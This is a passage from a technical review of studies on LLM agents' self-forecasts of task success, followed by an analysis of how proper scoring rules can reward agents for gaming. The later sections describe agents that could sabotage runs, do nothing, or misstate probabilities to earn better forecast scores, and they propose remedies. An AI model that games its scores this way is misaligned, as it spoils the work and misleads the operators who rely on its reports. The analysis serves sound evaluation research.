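*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments on coding tasks. Two of them collected forecasts but gave the model no decision to make.

In their simplest experiment, Barkan and colleagues showed Llama, GPT and Claude models the 1,140 short Python tasks of the BigCodeBench benchmark and asked how likely a single attempt was to succeed. The prompt warned that failing a later attempt would be "a very costly mistake". A separate prompt then had the model write the code. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning because a model could have used it to solve the task before giving its estimate.

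Every model overestimated its success rate, though most ranked the tasks better than chance. In the Claude family, overconfidence fell steadily as general capability rose, and the AUROC seemed to improve. The Llama and GPT models showed no such trends, but most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several of them.

The experiment on longer tasks used 499 repairs from SWE-bench Verified and ten models, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls and estimated its chance of success after every one. Barkan and colleagues expected the estimates to improve as the work went on, but for most models they didn't:

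- All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average. Only GPT-4o became substantially less so.
- Four of the ten models (GPT-4o, GPT 4.1, o1, and GPT 5.1 with reasoning off) had a significantly higher AUROC after submitting their work than after the first tool call.
- In the Sonnet models, the AUROC rose early and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence grew quickly in runs that succeeded, but it crept up in the failing runs too.
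- Models with reasoning switched on did no better than the others, and some did worse.

On SWE-bench Pro, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.5's estimates nearly always fell. Here the agent judged its own work in progress, which might explain the difference, but the models, tasks and prompts also differed.

An agent that can give up partway through faces the same threshold at each step, with $L$ covering only what it can still lose. If its confidence gradually rises during a failing run, it will tend to continue.

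### Contracts that can lose money

In the remaining experiment, each model played a software contractor offered nine BigCodeBench tasks in a row. For each task, it estimated its probability of success and decided whether to accept. A correct solution earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. Earlier contracts stayed in the conversation, along with the results of those the model had accepted. Each model completed 512 of these sequences, for a total of 4,608 decisions.

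When an agent declines a task, there is normally no outcome to show whether declining was right. Barkan and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing the contracts from 271 tasks that all the models had solved beforehand and 193 that all had failed. They adjusted the lists for GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later. The 512 sequences cover every possible sequence of nine solvable or unsolvable tasks, so each contract had a 50% chance of being solvable whatever came before it. Accepting or declining every contract earns $0 on average, while a perfect forecaster earns an average of $0.50 per contract.

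| Model | What happened over the nine contracts |
|---|---|
| GPT 4.1 | Estimates and acceptance rate hardly changed; profit stayed near zero |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Accepted about half the contracts from the fifth onwards; profit rose |
| Other Claude Sonnet models, GPT 4.5 | Profit rose greatly |
| Claude Opus 4 | Did worse than every Sonnet model |

Sonnet 3.5 made more money without getting better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones, since its AUROC did not improve. An agent can do this by accepting fewer tasks, as an invented example shows. Suppose five of ten contracts are solvable, and each success earns $1 while each failure loses $1. The agent forecasts a 0.9 chance of success on four of the solvable tasks and one unsolvable task, and 0.7 on the other five. If it accepts everything above 0.5, it takes all ten and breaks even. If it accepts only those above 0.8, with the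 same forecasts, it takes five, wins four and makes $3.

Even after repeated failures, every model's average estimate stayed above 50%. The contracts were probably easier to judge than ordinary work, because the selection left out the 676 tasks that only some models solved.

### How rational the decisions were

To find out whether the models acted on their estimates, Barkan and colleagues grouped each model's decisions by its profit so far, $w$. For each $w$, they found the threshold estimate $t_w$ that best separated accepted from declined contracts. For every model, these thresholds sorted nearly all the decisions correctly.

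They then worked out how much each model seemed to value money. Let $u(w)$ be the value of having $w$ dollars. An agent whose estimate is exactly at the threshold should be indifferent between accepting and declining, so

$$t_w\,u(w+1) + (1-t_w)\,u(w-1) = u(w).$$

Setting $u(0)=0$ and $u(1)=1$ fixes all the other values. For example, a threshold of 0.7 at $w=0$ gives $u(-1) = -0.7/0.3 = -2.33$, so losing a dollar matters 2.33 times as much as winning one. By this measure, all the models were risk-averse. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions were approximately rational given the probabilities they stated, and that the poor results came from errors in those probabilities.

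Part of this evidence is weaker than it looks. They count it in the models' favour that $u$ always rises with wealth, as it should for a rational agent. But rearranging the equation gives

$$u(w+1)-u(w) = \frac{1-t_w}{t_w}\,\bigl(u(w)-u(w-1)\bigr),$$

so $u$ has to rise whenever the thresholds lie between 0 and 1. The thresholds themselves are better evidence, though less so for a model that accepts almost everything. If it accepts 95% of contracts, a threshold of zero already sorts 95% of its decisions correctly. The finding is more convincing for Sonnet 3.5, which accepted about half.

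Another possible explanation for the risk aversion is that the model may have learned to discount its own forecasts, as the prompt encouraged by telling it to be "more judicious" after failures. If tasks it rates at 70% actually succeed half the time, a threshold of 0.7 maximizes expected profit. In that case, an operator who applied the 0.5 rule to the model's stated probabilities would do worse than one who left the decision to the model.

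### When the penalty changes

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They gave ten models exam-style questions worth one point for a right answer, $-\lambda$ for a wrong one and zero for abstaining. The prompt stated the penalty $\lambda$, which ranged from 0.1 to 100. Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the probability of being right is above $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is 0.91 for a penalty of 10 and 0.99 for a penalty of 100. The models almost never abstained, even at the highest penalties, and their stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty.

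Wang and colleagues also calculated what each model would have scored if it had followed its own estimates. These are some of the results for penalties of 10 and above on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Scores are points divided by $1+\lambda$, and a model that always abstained would score 0.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Actual score | Score if it had followed its estimates |
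|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.85 | −0.78 | −0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | −0.69 | 0.00 |

GPT-5-nano's loss came almost entirely from failing to act on its estimates. On average, it put its chance of being correct at about 50%, but it answered anyway, even though it needed to be at least 91% sure. Gemini 2.5 Flash would still have had more than half its loss if it had acted on its estimates, because they were much too high.

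The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Barkan and colleagues used a single payoff, so a model that always accepts anything it rates above 70% would look rational in their test, even though it would still accept at 71% if a failure cost $100. Their models also received feedback and strong encouragement to decline, and decided whether to accept before doing the work.

Models may have difficulty partly because they must turn a penalty into a threshold. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, told models to abstain below a given level of confidence. When they varied that level, the models used their confidence to follow the instruction. Wang and colleagues told models to use their confidence but gave them no threshold, and this changed almost nothing. The two groups tested different models, so this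 explanation is only a guess. If it is right, an operator could calculate the threshold and put it in the prompt.

### Decisions that change while the probability stays put

Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, tried to separate belief from action by using questions that nobody can reliably answer. The model plays an analyst's assistant, and a client asks whether a share price will be higher in ten trading days. The model can give a probability, search the web for information up to the present, or decline because the outcome is unpredictable. Twelve models were tested on 40 such cases, all dated after the models' training data ended. The answer turned out to be "yes" in half of them. Only the evidence in the prompt varied.

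| What the model saw | Share of decisions to answer |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 6.5% |
| Two prices | 14.8% |
| A full panel of technical indicators | 54.0% |
| A full panel for a different asset | 3.5% |

The right probability is close to 50% in every row. If a model's decision to answer depended on its forecast of the price, a panel could make it answer more often only by changing that forecast. But the share of answers rose by 48 percentage points, while the average distance of the stated probabilities from 50% rose only from 4.7 to 7.7 points. In a related experiment, the models correctly answered almost every question that a panel did settle, such as whether an indicator was above a certain value, so they could read the panels well enough.

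Aggarwal then tested whether the panel's contents mattered, using 24 new events. In one version, six indicators came from an earlier date for the same asset. In another, every number on the panel was false. The models answered 37.6% of the time with the real panel, 38.3% with the six outdated indicators and 36.8% with the entirely false panel. With a shorter real panel, they answered 24.5% of the time. Aggarwal sometimes calls this last condition "no panel", although it included the price and two indicators. On average, the false panels raised the answer rate above that of the shorter panel about as much as the full real panel did.

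The average hides large differences between models:

| Model | Short panel | Full real panel | False indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.2% | 62.5% | 70.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 45.8% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 12.5% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 4–17% | 4–17% |
| Two OpenAI models, Gemma | 88–100% | 88–100% | 88–100% |
| Four others | 0% | 0% | 0% |

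The gap between belief and action is also less clear than the 48-point rise suggests. Aggarwal counts any answer as a commitment, even "52%", and the prompt sets no penalty for answering. With the full panel, only 7.5% of decisions were answers at least 15 points away from 50%. Most of the others in effect told the client that the price could go either way. That isn't reckless, but the answers weren't useful either, since their average Brier score was 0.281, worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%.

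The measurement of belief is also incomplete. The prompt asks for a probability only if the model chooses to answer, so we don't know what probabilities the models would have given when they declined. If the models followed that instruction, the average for the bare question is based on about 31 answers, compared with 257 for the full panel.

A model's decision to answer should depend on whether it thinks it knows anything useful, and there is some evidence that this belief did change. In a smaller experiment, Aggarwal asked seven models how much of an edge they had. As the panel grew from no indicators to seven, the models' answer rate rose from 0% to 50%, and their average reported edge rose from 2.0 to 14.1. The panels may have persuaded some models that they could forecast the price, even though their forecasts stayed near 50%.

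### How asking changes the decision

Aggarwal also told the models to classify each question as knowable or not before they acted. With the full panel, they called 90% of the questions unknowable, and the overall share of questions they answered dropped from 54.0% to 10.2%. Across the bare and full-panel conditions, they answered only 4 of the 910 questions they had called unknowable. An instruction of the same length to be thorough and diligent lowered the share only to 47.6%, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the drop.

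This complicates any test that asks for a forecast first. Without the question, the models often answered even when they would probably have called the outcome unknowable if asked. Once they had stated that judgment, they nearly always acted on it. An experimenter who ran only the condition with the question would conclude that these models act on their judgments, when much of the agreement came from asking the question.

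In the contractor experiment, the model had to give its probability and then its decision in one reply, and a model that has just written "30%" is likely to write "no" next. Barkan and colleagues had no group that decided without giving a probability, so we can't tell from their data how much of the apparent rationality came from this format. The decision might also have influenced the probability. If reported confidence reflects willingness to commit more than correctness, as the title of *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) suggests, the probability and decision would agree even if the model never used its forecast to decide.

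Asking agents for a probability may change their behaviour less than Aggarwal's instruction, which more directly encourages them to decline. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy on eight question sets was the same with and without a request for confidence. But those models had to answer every question, so the result is little evidence of how such a request affects decisions to attempt or decline.

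Kumaran and colleagues recorded each model's confidence before it had any option to abstain, then presented the same 1,000 questions again with that option. The earlier confidence predicted which questions the models would decline. In one model, Gemma 3 27B, they also altered the internal activity associated with confidence. The model abstained more when they suppressed this activity and less when they boosted it. Models therefore seem to make some use of their confidence even when they haven't just been asked about it, at least on multiple-choice questions.

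### A control group that isn't asked

To measure the effect of asking, an experimenter needs a group of agents that act without giving a forecast. For the contractor experiment, this would mean randomly assigning fresh copies of the same model to three versions of the prompt, with the same contracts and payoffs in each:

1. The agent decides whether to accept, and nobody asks for a probability.
2. The agent gives a probability and then decides.
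3. The agent answers an unrelated question of similar length, such as which libraries the task uses, and then decides.

If the first group accepts 80% of contracts and the second 55%, asking for a forecast has changed the agents' behaviour. If the third group also accepts about 55%, the cause is probably the extra step rather than the forecast. The comparison should also include success rates and costs, because an agent that has just forecast 40% might work more carefully or give up sooner.

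The experimenter can still get forecasts to score from the first group by copying the conversation just before the decision and asking the copy for a probability, while the original carries on undisturbed. In long runs, the experimenter can do this at every step. Li and colleagues found the same overall pattern whether confidence was stated during a run or in a separate call, which suggests that little is lost by asking outside the run. Another copy has to attempt the tasks that the agent declines, or the experimenter will see outcomes only for the tasks it accepted.

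Such a test needs about 390 independent decisions per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between acceptance rates of 50% and 60%. With 100 per group, it would reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more. That would have been enough to detect the effect of Aggarwal's instruction, but perhaps not the effect of simply asking for a probability.

Comparison with the group that isn't asked for forecasts can also show whether agents choose more predictable actions when their forecasts count. Barkan and colleagues may have encouraged this in their long coding tasks by telling the models that they would be judged on their estimates and not on whether they solved the task. Running a research agent with and without its prediction step is a similar comparison. If asking for forecasts improves decisions, an operator can keep the question in the deployed system,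 and the forecasts from the test will then apply to the agent that people use.

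## Scoring an agent that can influence the outcome it forecasts

The proof that the Brier score rewards honest forecasts assumes that the chance of success is fixed. An agent that acts can change that chance by choosing an action whose result is easy to predict. Its forecast can also change the result, for example if a person reads it and steps in. In either case, a strictly proper score may reward the agent for worse work or for a dishonest forecast.

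### When doing nothing scores best

In the broken web service example, the agent can attempt a repair, which succeeds 70% of the time, or do nothing, in which case the service recovers 2% of the time. The agent knows both figures. The experimenter asks it for one probability of success and applies the Brier score to that forecast, whatever the agent then does.

An honest forecast of an event with probability $p$ has an expected Brier score of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 if the agent attempts the repair and 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196 if it does nothing. Lower scores are better, so the agent can expect a score more than ten times better if it does nothing. It would get a perfect score if it made the service impossible to recover and forecast 0.

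The agent hasn't lied in any of these cases. The Brier score depends partly on how predictable the event is, which the agent controls here.

The other measures don't catch the problem, and some make it worse. Suppose a second agent flips a coin before each run, attempts the repair on heads and does nothing on tails, and forecasts 0.7 or 0.02 accordingly. Over many runs, it compares with an agent that always attempts the repair as follows:

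| | Always repairs | Flips a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 70% | 36% |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.115 |
| Skill score against its own success rate | 0 | 0.50 |

An agent that flips a coin to decide whether to sabotage each run seems to have excellent discrimination, but only because it knows which runs it sabotages. Comparisons of agents' forecasts should therefore include their success rates too.

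### When the forecast changes the result

A forecast that influences its own outcome is called performative. Suppose the operator reads the agent's forecast $f$ and gives more time and computing power to repairs that look promising, so that the chance of success becomes $0.3 + 0.5f$. A forecast of 0.2 leads to a 0.4 chance of success, and a forecast of 0.9 leads to a 0.75 chance.

Only one forecast matches the chance that it produces. Solving $f = 0.3 + 0.5f$ gives $f = 0.6$. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call such a forecast a fixed point and use it as their standard of honesty. But putting $q = 0.3 + 0.5f$ into the expected Brier score gives

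$$f^2 - 2f(0.3+0.5f) + 0.3 + 0.5f = 0.3 - 0.1f,$$

which keeps improving as $f$ rises. The best report is 1. Success then has a chance of only 0.8, but the expected score is 0.20, compared with 0.24 for the honest 0.6.

In this example the exaggeration at least helps the service. If the chance of success were instead $0.2 + 0.5f$, the fixed point would be 0.4 and the expected score $0.2 + 0.1f$. The agent would score best by reporting 0, which would discourage the operator and lower the success rate from 40% to 20%.

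The log score makes the exaggeration smaller because it gives an infinite penalty for a failure after a forecast of 1. In the first example, the best report under the log score is about 0.82, and the true chance is then 0.71. But changing the score can't remove the problem in general. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper score has cases in which the only fixed point isn't the best report. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect outcomes, the best report is almost never a fixed point.

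They also show that, for a yes-or-no event and the Brier score, the gap between the best report and the resulting chance is at most the strength of the influence times the report's distance from 0.5. If moving the forecast from 0 to 1 changes the chance of success by 10 percentage points, the best report is off by at most 5 points. An operator who barely reacts to forecasts can probably ignore the problem.

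Specially designed scoring rules can bring the best report as close to a fixed point as the designer likes, but only for yes-or-no events. These rules also make accuracy matter exponentially more at some probabilities than at others, so an AI trained with such a rule might forecast well near 2/3 and badly near 1/2.

Hiding the forecast until the run is over is much simpler, but then nobody can use it to help with the run. If people need to see the forecast during the run, the developer can repeatedly retrain the forecaster on the outcomes its previous forecasts produced, without rewarding it for influencing them. In the first example, forecasts that started at 1 would fall to 0.8, 0.7, 0.65 and eventually 0.6.

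Retraining can still settle on an undesirable forecast if there are several fixed points. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers withdraw their money if the forecast is high. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each make the probability of a run match the forecast. The expected Brier score is 0.09 for both the 10% and the 90% forecast, so it gives no reason to prefer the 10% forecast, which would probably save the bank.

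### A forecast for each action

Sometimes no forecast can match the actual chance of success, because the forecast determines who does the work. Suppose an agent fixes 40% of faults when it works alone, and a person who fixes 95% takes over whenever the agent forecasts a chance of success below 50%. Any forecast below 50% then makes success 95% likely, while any forecast of 50% or more leaves it 40% likely.

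The agent can avoid this by giving a conditional forecast: 40% if it works alone and 95% if a person takes over. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that a correct conditional forecast exists if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action named in the condition. An agent that carries out its own repairs may not meet this requirement, because "attempt a repair" covers careless attempts as well as careful ones, and an agent that has forecast failure could make a careless one. The requirement is easier to meet if the action is a fixed patch that a script applies.

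Conditional forecasts are also hard to score, because the experimenter normally sees the result of only one action. Boeken and colleagues therefore call a conditional forecast observationally correct if it is right for every action that has some chance of being taken, and counterfactually correct if it is right for the actions that have no chance of being taken.

A forecaster can sometimes improve its score by misreporting when its forecasts determine which action is taken. In an example adapted from a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm, one action succeeds 50% of the time and another 25%, and a decision-maker always takes the action with the higher forecast. If the forecaster honestly reports 0.5 and 0.25, the decision-maker takes the first action and the expected Brier score is 0.25. If it reports 0.2 and 0.25 instead, the decision-maker takes the second action and the expected score improves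 to about 0.19. The false forecast of 0.2 is never scored, because the decision-maker never takes the first action. The second action succeeds 25% of the time, as forecast, so the records show perfect calibration.

Other scores share this problem with the Brier score. According to *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric score gives the right incentives when the decision-maker always takes the action with the best forecast. Symmetric scores, which include the Brier and log scores, treat success and failure alike. Boeken and colleagues add that if forecasts can affect the choice of action in any way, ordinary scores may not even elicit correct forecasts for the actions that are taken.

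### Choosing the action at random

The forecaster wasn't penalized for the false forecast of 0.2 because the decision-maker never tried the action. If every action has some chance of being taken, any forecast could be tested. But random choice alone isn't enough to ensure honest forecasts, because a forecaster can still improve its score by making hard-to-predict actions rare.

Chen, Kash, Ruberry and Shnayder proposed the missing step in 2011, which is to divide each score by the probability of the action taken. Let $\pi_a$ be the probability that the experimenter takes action $a$, $p_a$ its chance of success and $f_a$ the forecast. Without the division, the expected Brier score is

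$$\sum_a \pi_a\left[(f_a-p_a)^2 + p_a(1-p_a)\right].$$

With the division, each $\pi_a$ cancels and the expected score is

$$\sum_a \left[(f_a-p_a)^2 + p_a(1-p_a)\right].$$

The second term in the brackets no longer depends on the forecaster's reports, so the forecaster does best by setting every $f_a$ to $p_a$. An error in the forecast for an action taken once in twenty runs affects the score only in that run, but it counts twenty times as much there.

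To see the effect of the division, suppose a script either attempts the repair or does nothing. It picks the action with the higher forecast 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time.

| Forecasts (repair, nothing) | Chance of repair | Expected score, undivided | Expected score, divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: 0.70, 0.02 | 95% | 0.200 | 0.230 |
| False: 0.01, 0.02 | 5% | 0.053 | 0.706 |

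With the division, the honest forecast clearly scores better than the false one, which would otherwise score much better despite the random choice. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) points out that this works even if forecasters don't know the exact probabilities, as long as they trust that every action has a chance of being taken.

Dividing by the probability of the action makes the score noisier. About once in a thousand runs, the script does nothing and the service recovers anyway. An honest forecaster's Brier score for that run is 0.96, which becomes 19.2 when divided by 0.05. In this example, the standard deviation of a single run's score rises from 0.19 to 0.63, so the experimenter needs more than ten times as many runs to estimate the average with the same precision. If the script takes the less promising action only 1% of the time, the standard deviation is 1.37.

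The experimenter also has to take some actions that look bad. This is acceptable if it means leaving a test server broken in one run out of twenty, but not if it means deleting a production database. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) offers a way around this for some decisions. Experts forecast a related quantity, and the decision maker takes the action with the best forecasts. For two candidate patches, the related quantity might be how each performs in a test environment, which the experimenter can observe whichever patch goes live. The usefulness of the forecasts then depends on how realistic the test environment is.

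Another option is to assign the agent's actions. RehearsalBench, a benchmark of forecasts about changes to a company, does this for every model. This approach measures how well a model predicts the effects of actions it is given, but not of those it would choose.

### Repeating the run

Software agents have an advantage over weather forecasters here, because an experimenter can often reset the environment and repeat a run. Boeken and colleagues use repetition to remove the part of the score that comes from unpredictability. If $n$ runs with the same action and forecast have a success rate of $\hat{p}$, the score is

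$$(\hat{p}-f)^2 - \frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n-1}.$$

The first term is the squared gap between the forecast and the observed success rate. The second term subtracts the average amount that random variation adds to this squared gap. The expected score is therefore $(f-p)^2$, where $f$ is the forecast and $p$ is the true probability of success given that forecast.

This fixes both worked examples. An honest forecast has an expected score of 0 whether the agent makes the repair or does nothing, so the agent no longer gets a better score by leaving the service broken. When a forecast of $f$ changes the chance of success to $0.3 + 0.5f$, the expected score is $(0.5f-0.3)^2$, which is 0 only for the honest forecast of 0.6.

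The method needs at least two runs for each action and preferably many more, which is slow when each run takes hours. It also gives the agent no reason to attempt the repair, since doing nothing scores equally well.

### Paying for success

The experimenter can give the agent that reason by scoring it on the result of the decision. Boeken and colleagues call this a utility score and credit Oesterheld and Conitzer's 2020 paper on decision scoring rules with the proof that it works for conditional forecasts. Honest forecasts lead to the best action, so no other forecasts can score higher, but many score just as high. For example, forecasts of 0.99 for the repair and 0.5 for doing nothing also lead to the repair, so they would get the same score.

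A combined reward can fix this. Suppose the agent gets 1 point for a success and loses its Brier score. The expected reward is

$$p - \left[(f-p)^2 + p(1-p)\right] = p^2 - (f-p)^2.$$

The agent now does best by choosing the action with the highest chance of success and honestly forecasting that chance. The expected reward is 0.49 for the repair and 0.0004 for doing nothing. Othman and Sandholm's result doesn't rule this out, because the reward treats success and failure differently. For more general outcomes, Boeken and colleagues also add a proper score to the payment, but the score has to be smaller than the difference in value between any two actions, so the designer needs to know how small that difference might be.

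The combined reward doesn't help if the forecast changes the result. If the chance of success is $0.3 + 0.5f$, the expected reward is $0.6f$, so the agent has even more reason to report 1. Reporting 1 might be what the operator wants for the service, but it makes the forecast useless as a probability.

The agent's score also has to reflect what the operator stands to lose. Suppose the agent's chance of success is 0.35 and the operator lets it proceed only if it forecasts at least 0.5, because a failure loses as much as a success gains. If the agent forecasts honestly, it is stopped and scores 0. If it forecasts 0.5, it scores 0.35² − 0.15² = 0.10 on average, so it has an incentive to exaggerate. Deducting 1 point for each failure removes this incentive. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) addresses the more general problem with scores designed to keep experts truthful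 even when they care which decision is made.

### Using a separate forecaster

A forecaster that doesn't act, like the estimators in the SWE-bench Pro experiment, can't bring about outcomes that are easy to forecast. But its forecasts aren't the acting agent's own, and they can still affect the outcome if the operator uses them to make decisions.

*Joint Scoring Rules* proposes scoring several forecasters against each other. If two forecasters both forecast a 2% chance of success if the operator does nothing, neither gains on the other when the operator does nothing, even if the result was easy to predict. If one understates the chance that a repair will work, the other can gain by giving the correct figure. The operator takes the action with the best forecast from any forecaster, and the paper proves that this leads to the right action in equilibrium. The proof assumes that the forecasters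 compete. Two copies of the same model might make the same mistake, and then neither would have a reason to correct the other.

Even a separate, accurate forecaster can do harm when its warnings interrupt a run. In *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026), a critic, a small model that judges another model's work, estimated the probability of failure while an agent was working. The researchers trained the critic on 7,636 steps from earlier runs, labelled by whether the run succeeded. Its AUROC was 0.94 on tasks it hadn't seen in training.

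They then let the critic interrupt three agents. If the estimated probability of failure exceeded 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a prompt to reconsider. They tested each intervention with and without adjusting the critic's probabilities for overconfidence, making four versions. The table gives the success rates on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, and GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants.

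| Agent | HotPotQA, no critic | HotPotQA, with critic | GAIA, no critic | GAIA, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57% | 50–55% | 19% | 9–15% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70% | 67–70% | 34% | 23–31% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64% | 35–39% | 47% | 12–17% |

No version raised the success rate of any agent on either benchmark. The abstract gives the largest fall as 26 percentage points, but that figure is for the least harmful version on HotPotQA. MiniMax's success rate fell by up to 29 points on HotPotQA and by 30 to 34 points on GAIA, although GAIA had only 30 tasks.

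Much of the damage came from interrupting agents that already had the right answer. In one run, Qwen immediately gave the correct answer, "1974", but after three interruptions it searched extensively and answered "2004". MiniMax often used up its allowed steps without answering, and the share of HotPotQA runs with no answer rose from 3% to 46%. Qwen's success rate was 49% when it was interrupted at random and 51% when the critic interrupted it at the same rate. Most of the harm therefore seems to come from the interruptions themselves and not from their timing.

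An interruption from the critic can rescue a run that would have failed or spoil one that would have succeeded. In a pilot on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, Qwen failed 89% of the time without the critic. The critic rescued about 12% of these failures and spoiled about 56% of the successes. The expected gain in the success rate is therefore 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 percentage points. On the full set of tasks, the largest statistically significant gain was 2.8 points.

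Vasudev and colleagues recommend running such a pilot before using a critic, which seems sensible, but the estimates can be poor. Qwen succeeded in only about five of every 50 pilot tasks, so the figure of 56% is based on very few successes. The paper's counts for MiniMax are also puzzling, because 61 rescued runs and 62 spoiled ones across HotPotQA and GAIA don't fit such large falls in success.

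Warnings like these would distort any later score for the critic. When a false alarm causes a run to fail, the critic gets credit for predicting a failure that it caused. An operator could suppress a random 20% of the warnings and observe how those runs turn out without interruption. Each of those runs would count five times as much as a run in which the critic had no warning to give, because its weight is one divided by the 20% probability of suppression.

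### Whether agents exploit these incentives

The critic experiment shows that forecasts can strongly affect an agent's results, but not that a forecaster took advantage of this. Vasudev's team trained the critic on finished runs and did not reward it for being right about the runs it interrupted.

The rest of the case is theoretical. Oesterheld and colleagues rely on proofs and small numerical simulations. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) uses the same methods to show that proper scores can reward experts for manipulating the world. Boeken and colleagues test their repeated-run score on synthetic data. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) uses agents that learn, but in a simulation built to reward honest forecasts. None of these works shows an AI agent sabotaging a task or misreporting a probability to improve its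 forecasting score.

In the long coding tasks of Barkan and colleagues, the prompt made only the models' estimates count, so a model could have scored well by submitting nothing and forecasting a 0% chance of success. The researchers instead found overconfidence, which is the opposite of what this strategy would produce.

That is only mildly reassuring, because being told about a score in a prompt is very different from being trained on it over thousands of runs. During training, an agent could drift towards easy failures without planning to. A developer who trains an agent on its Brier score should check whether its success rate falls as its forecasts improve.

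## Scoring a forecast at every step: the Trajectory Proper Score

An agent that states its chance of success after every action produces a series of forecasts about a single outcome. Kaddour and colleagues scored each of their checkpoints separately, which leaves several scores per agent and no rule for combining them. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) proposes such a rule, the Trajectory Proper Score ("trajectory" is the paper's word for a run). It applies a proper score to each forecast and takes a weighted sum of the results, with weights the experimenter fixes beforehand. An agent gets the best expected score only by giving its honest probability at every step.

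### The target and the score

Let $h_t$ be the history at step $t$, meaning the task description and everything the agent has done and seen so far. With $Y=1$ for a success, the target is the chance of eventual success given that history:

$$q_t = P(Y=1 \mid h_t).$$

An experimenter could estimate $q_t$ by saving the state at step $t$ and letting the same agent finish the run many times. If 40 of 100 continuations succeed, $q_t$ is about 0.4. This chance depends on what the agent would do next, so the definition assumes a fixed agent. Raghu and colleagues therefore advise against using the score to train how an agent acts, because the agent could then improve its score by changing its own success rate.

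Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, estimate the chance that the run so far contains no critical error, rather than the chance of eventual success. They multiply the agent's confidence in each step, so the estimate can never rise. After ten steps at 0.95, it is about 0.60. The chance of eventual success can rise again when the agent notices and fixes a mistake. Another possible target is whether the current step is correct, but *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rejects this because several actions may be correct at the same step.

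Raghu and colleagues treat scores as rewards. With the sign turned round so that lower is better, a run with $T$ steps, forecasts $f_1, \dots, f_T$ and outcome $y$ scores

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\, \ell(f_t, y),$$

where $\ell$ is the Brier score, the log score or another strictly proper score, and the weights $w_t$ are positive and add up to 1. The default weights fall in a straight line:

$$w_t = \frac{2(T-t+1)}{T(T+1)}.$$

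For three steps they are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Suppose the agent forecasts 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and the run fails.

| Step | Forecast | Brier score | Weight | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 1/2 | 0.320 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1/3 | 0.083 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 1/6 | 0.007 |
| Total | | | 1 | 0.41 |

With equal weights the total is 0.31, because the good last forecast counts as much as the bad first one. If the run had succeeded, the front-loaded score would have been 0.21, and the equally weighted score would still have been 0.31.

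Front-loading gives the first five steps of a ten-step run 73% of the weight. The argument for it is that an early mistake in confidence can affect everything the agent does afterwards, and an early warning is more useful to a supervisor than a late one. But agents may know very little at that stage. In the search experiments of Li and colleagues, early confidence predicted outcomes poorly, and all five uncertainty measures still had an average AUROC below 0.70 when 90% of a run was over. On such tasks, a front-loaded score will mostly compare early guesses, and agents' scores will differ little.

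### Why honest forecasts score best

The proof extends the one for a single forecast. Take the Brier score and any step $t$. Given the history, the run succeeds with probability $q_t$, so the expected score of a forecast $f_t$ is $(f_t-q_t)^2 + q_t(1-q_t)$. Averaging over histories and adding up the steps gives

$$\sum_t w_t\, E\left[(f_t-q_t)^2\right] + \sum_t w_t\, E\left[q_t(1-q_t)\right].$$

The forecasts don't appear in the second sum. The first is zero if $f_t = q_t$ at every step. Otherwise it is positive, because every weight is positive. The honest sequence is therefore the only one with the best expected score. (With a weight of zero, the agent could say anything at that step without losing by it.)

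All the forecasts in a run concern the same outcome, so their errors are strongly related. The proof still holds, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values whether or not the terms are related. But a hundred runs of 30 steps give 3,000 forecasts and only 100 outcomes, so any confidence interval has to treat each run as a single observation.

### Honest forecasts have no predictable drift

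The true probabilities can rise and fall during a run, but an agent can't know beforehand which way they will go on average. In symbols,

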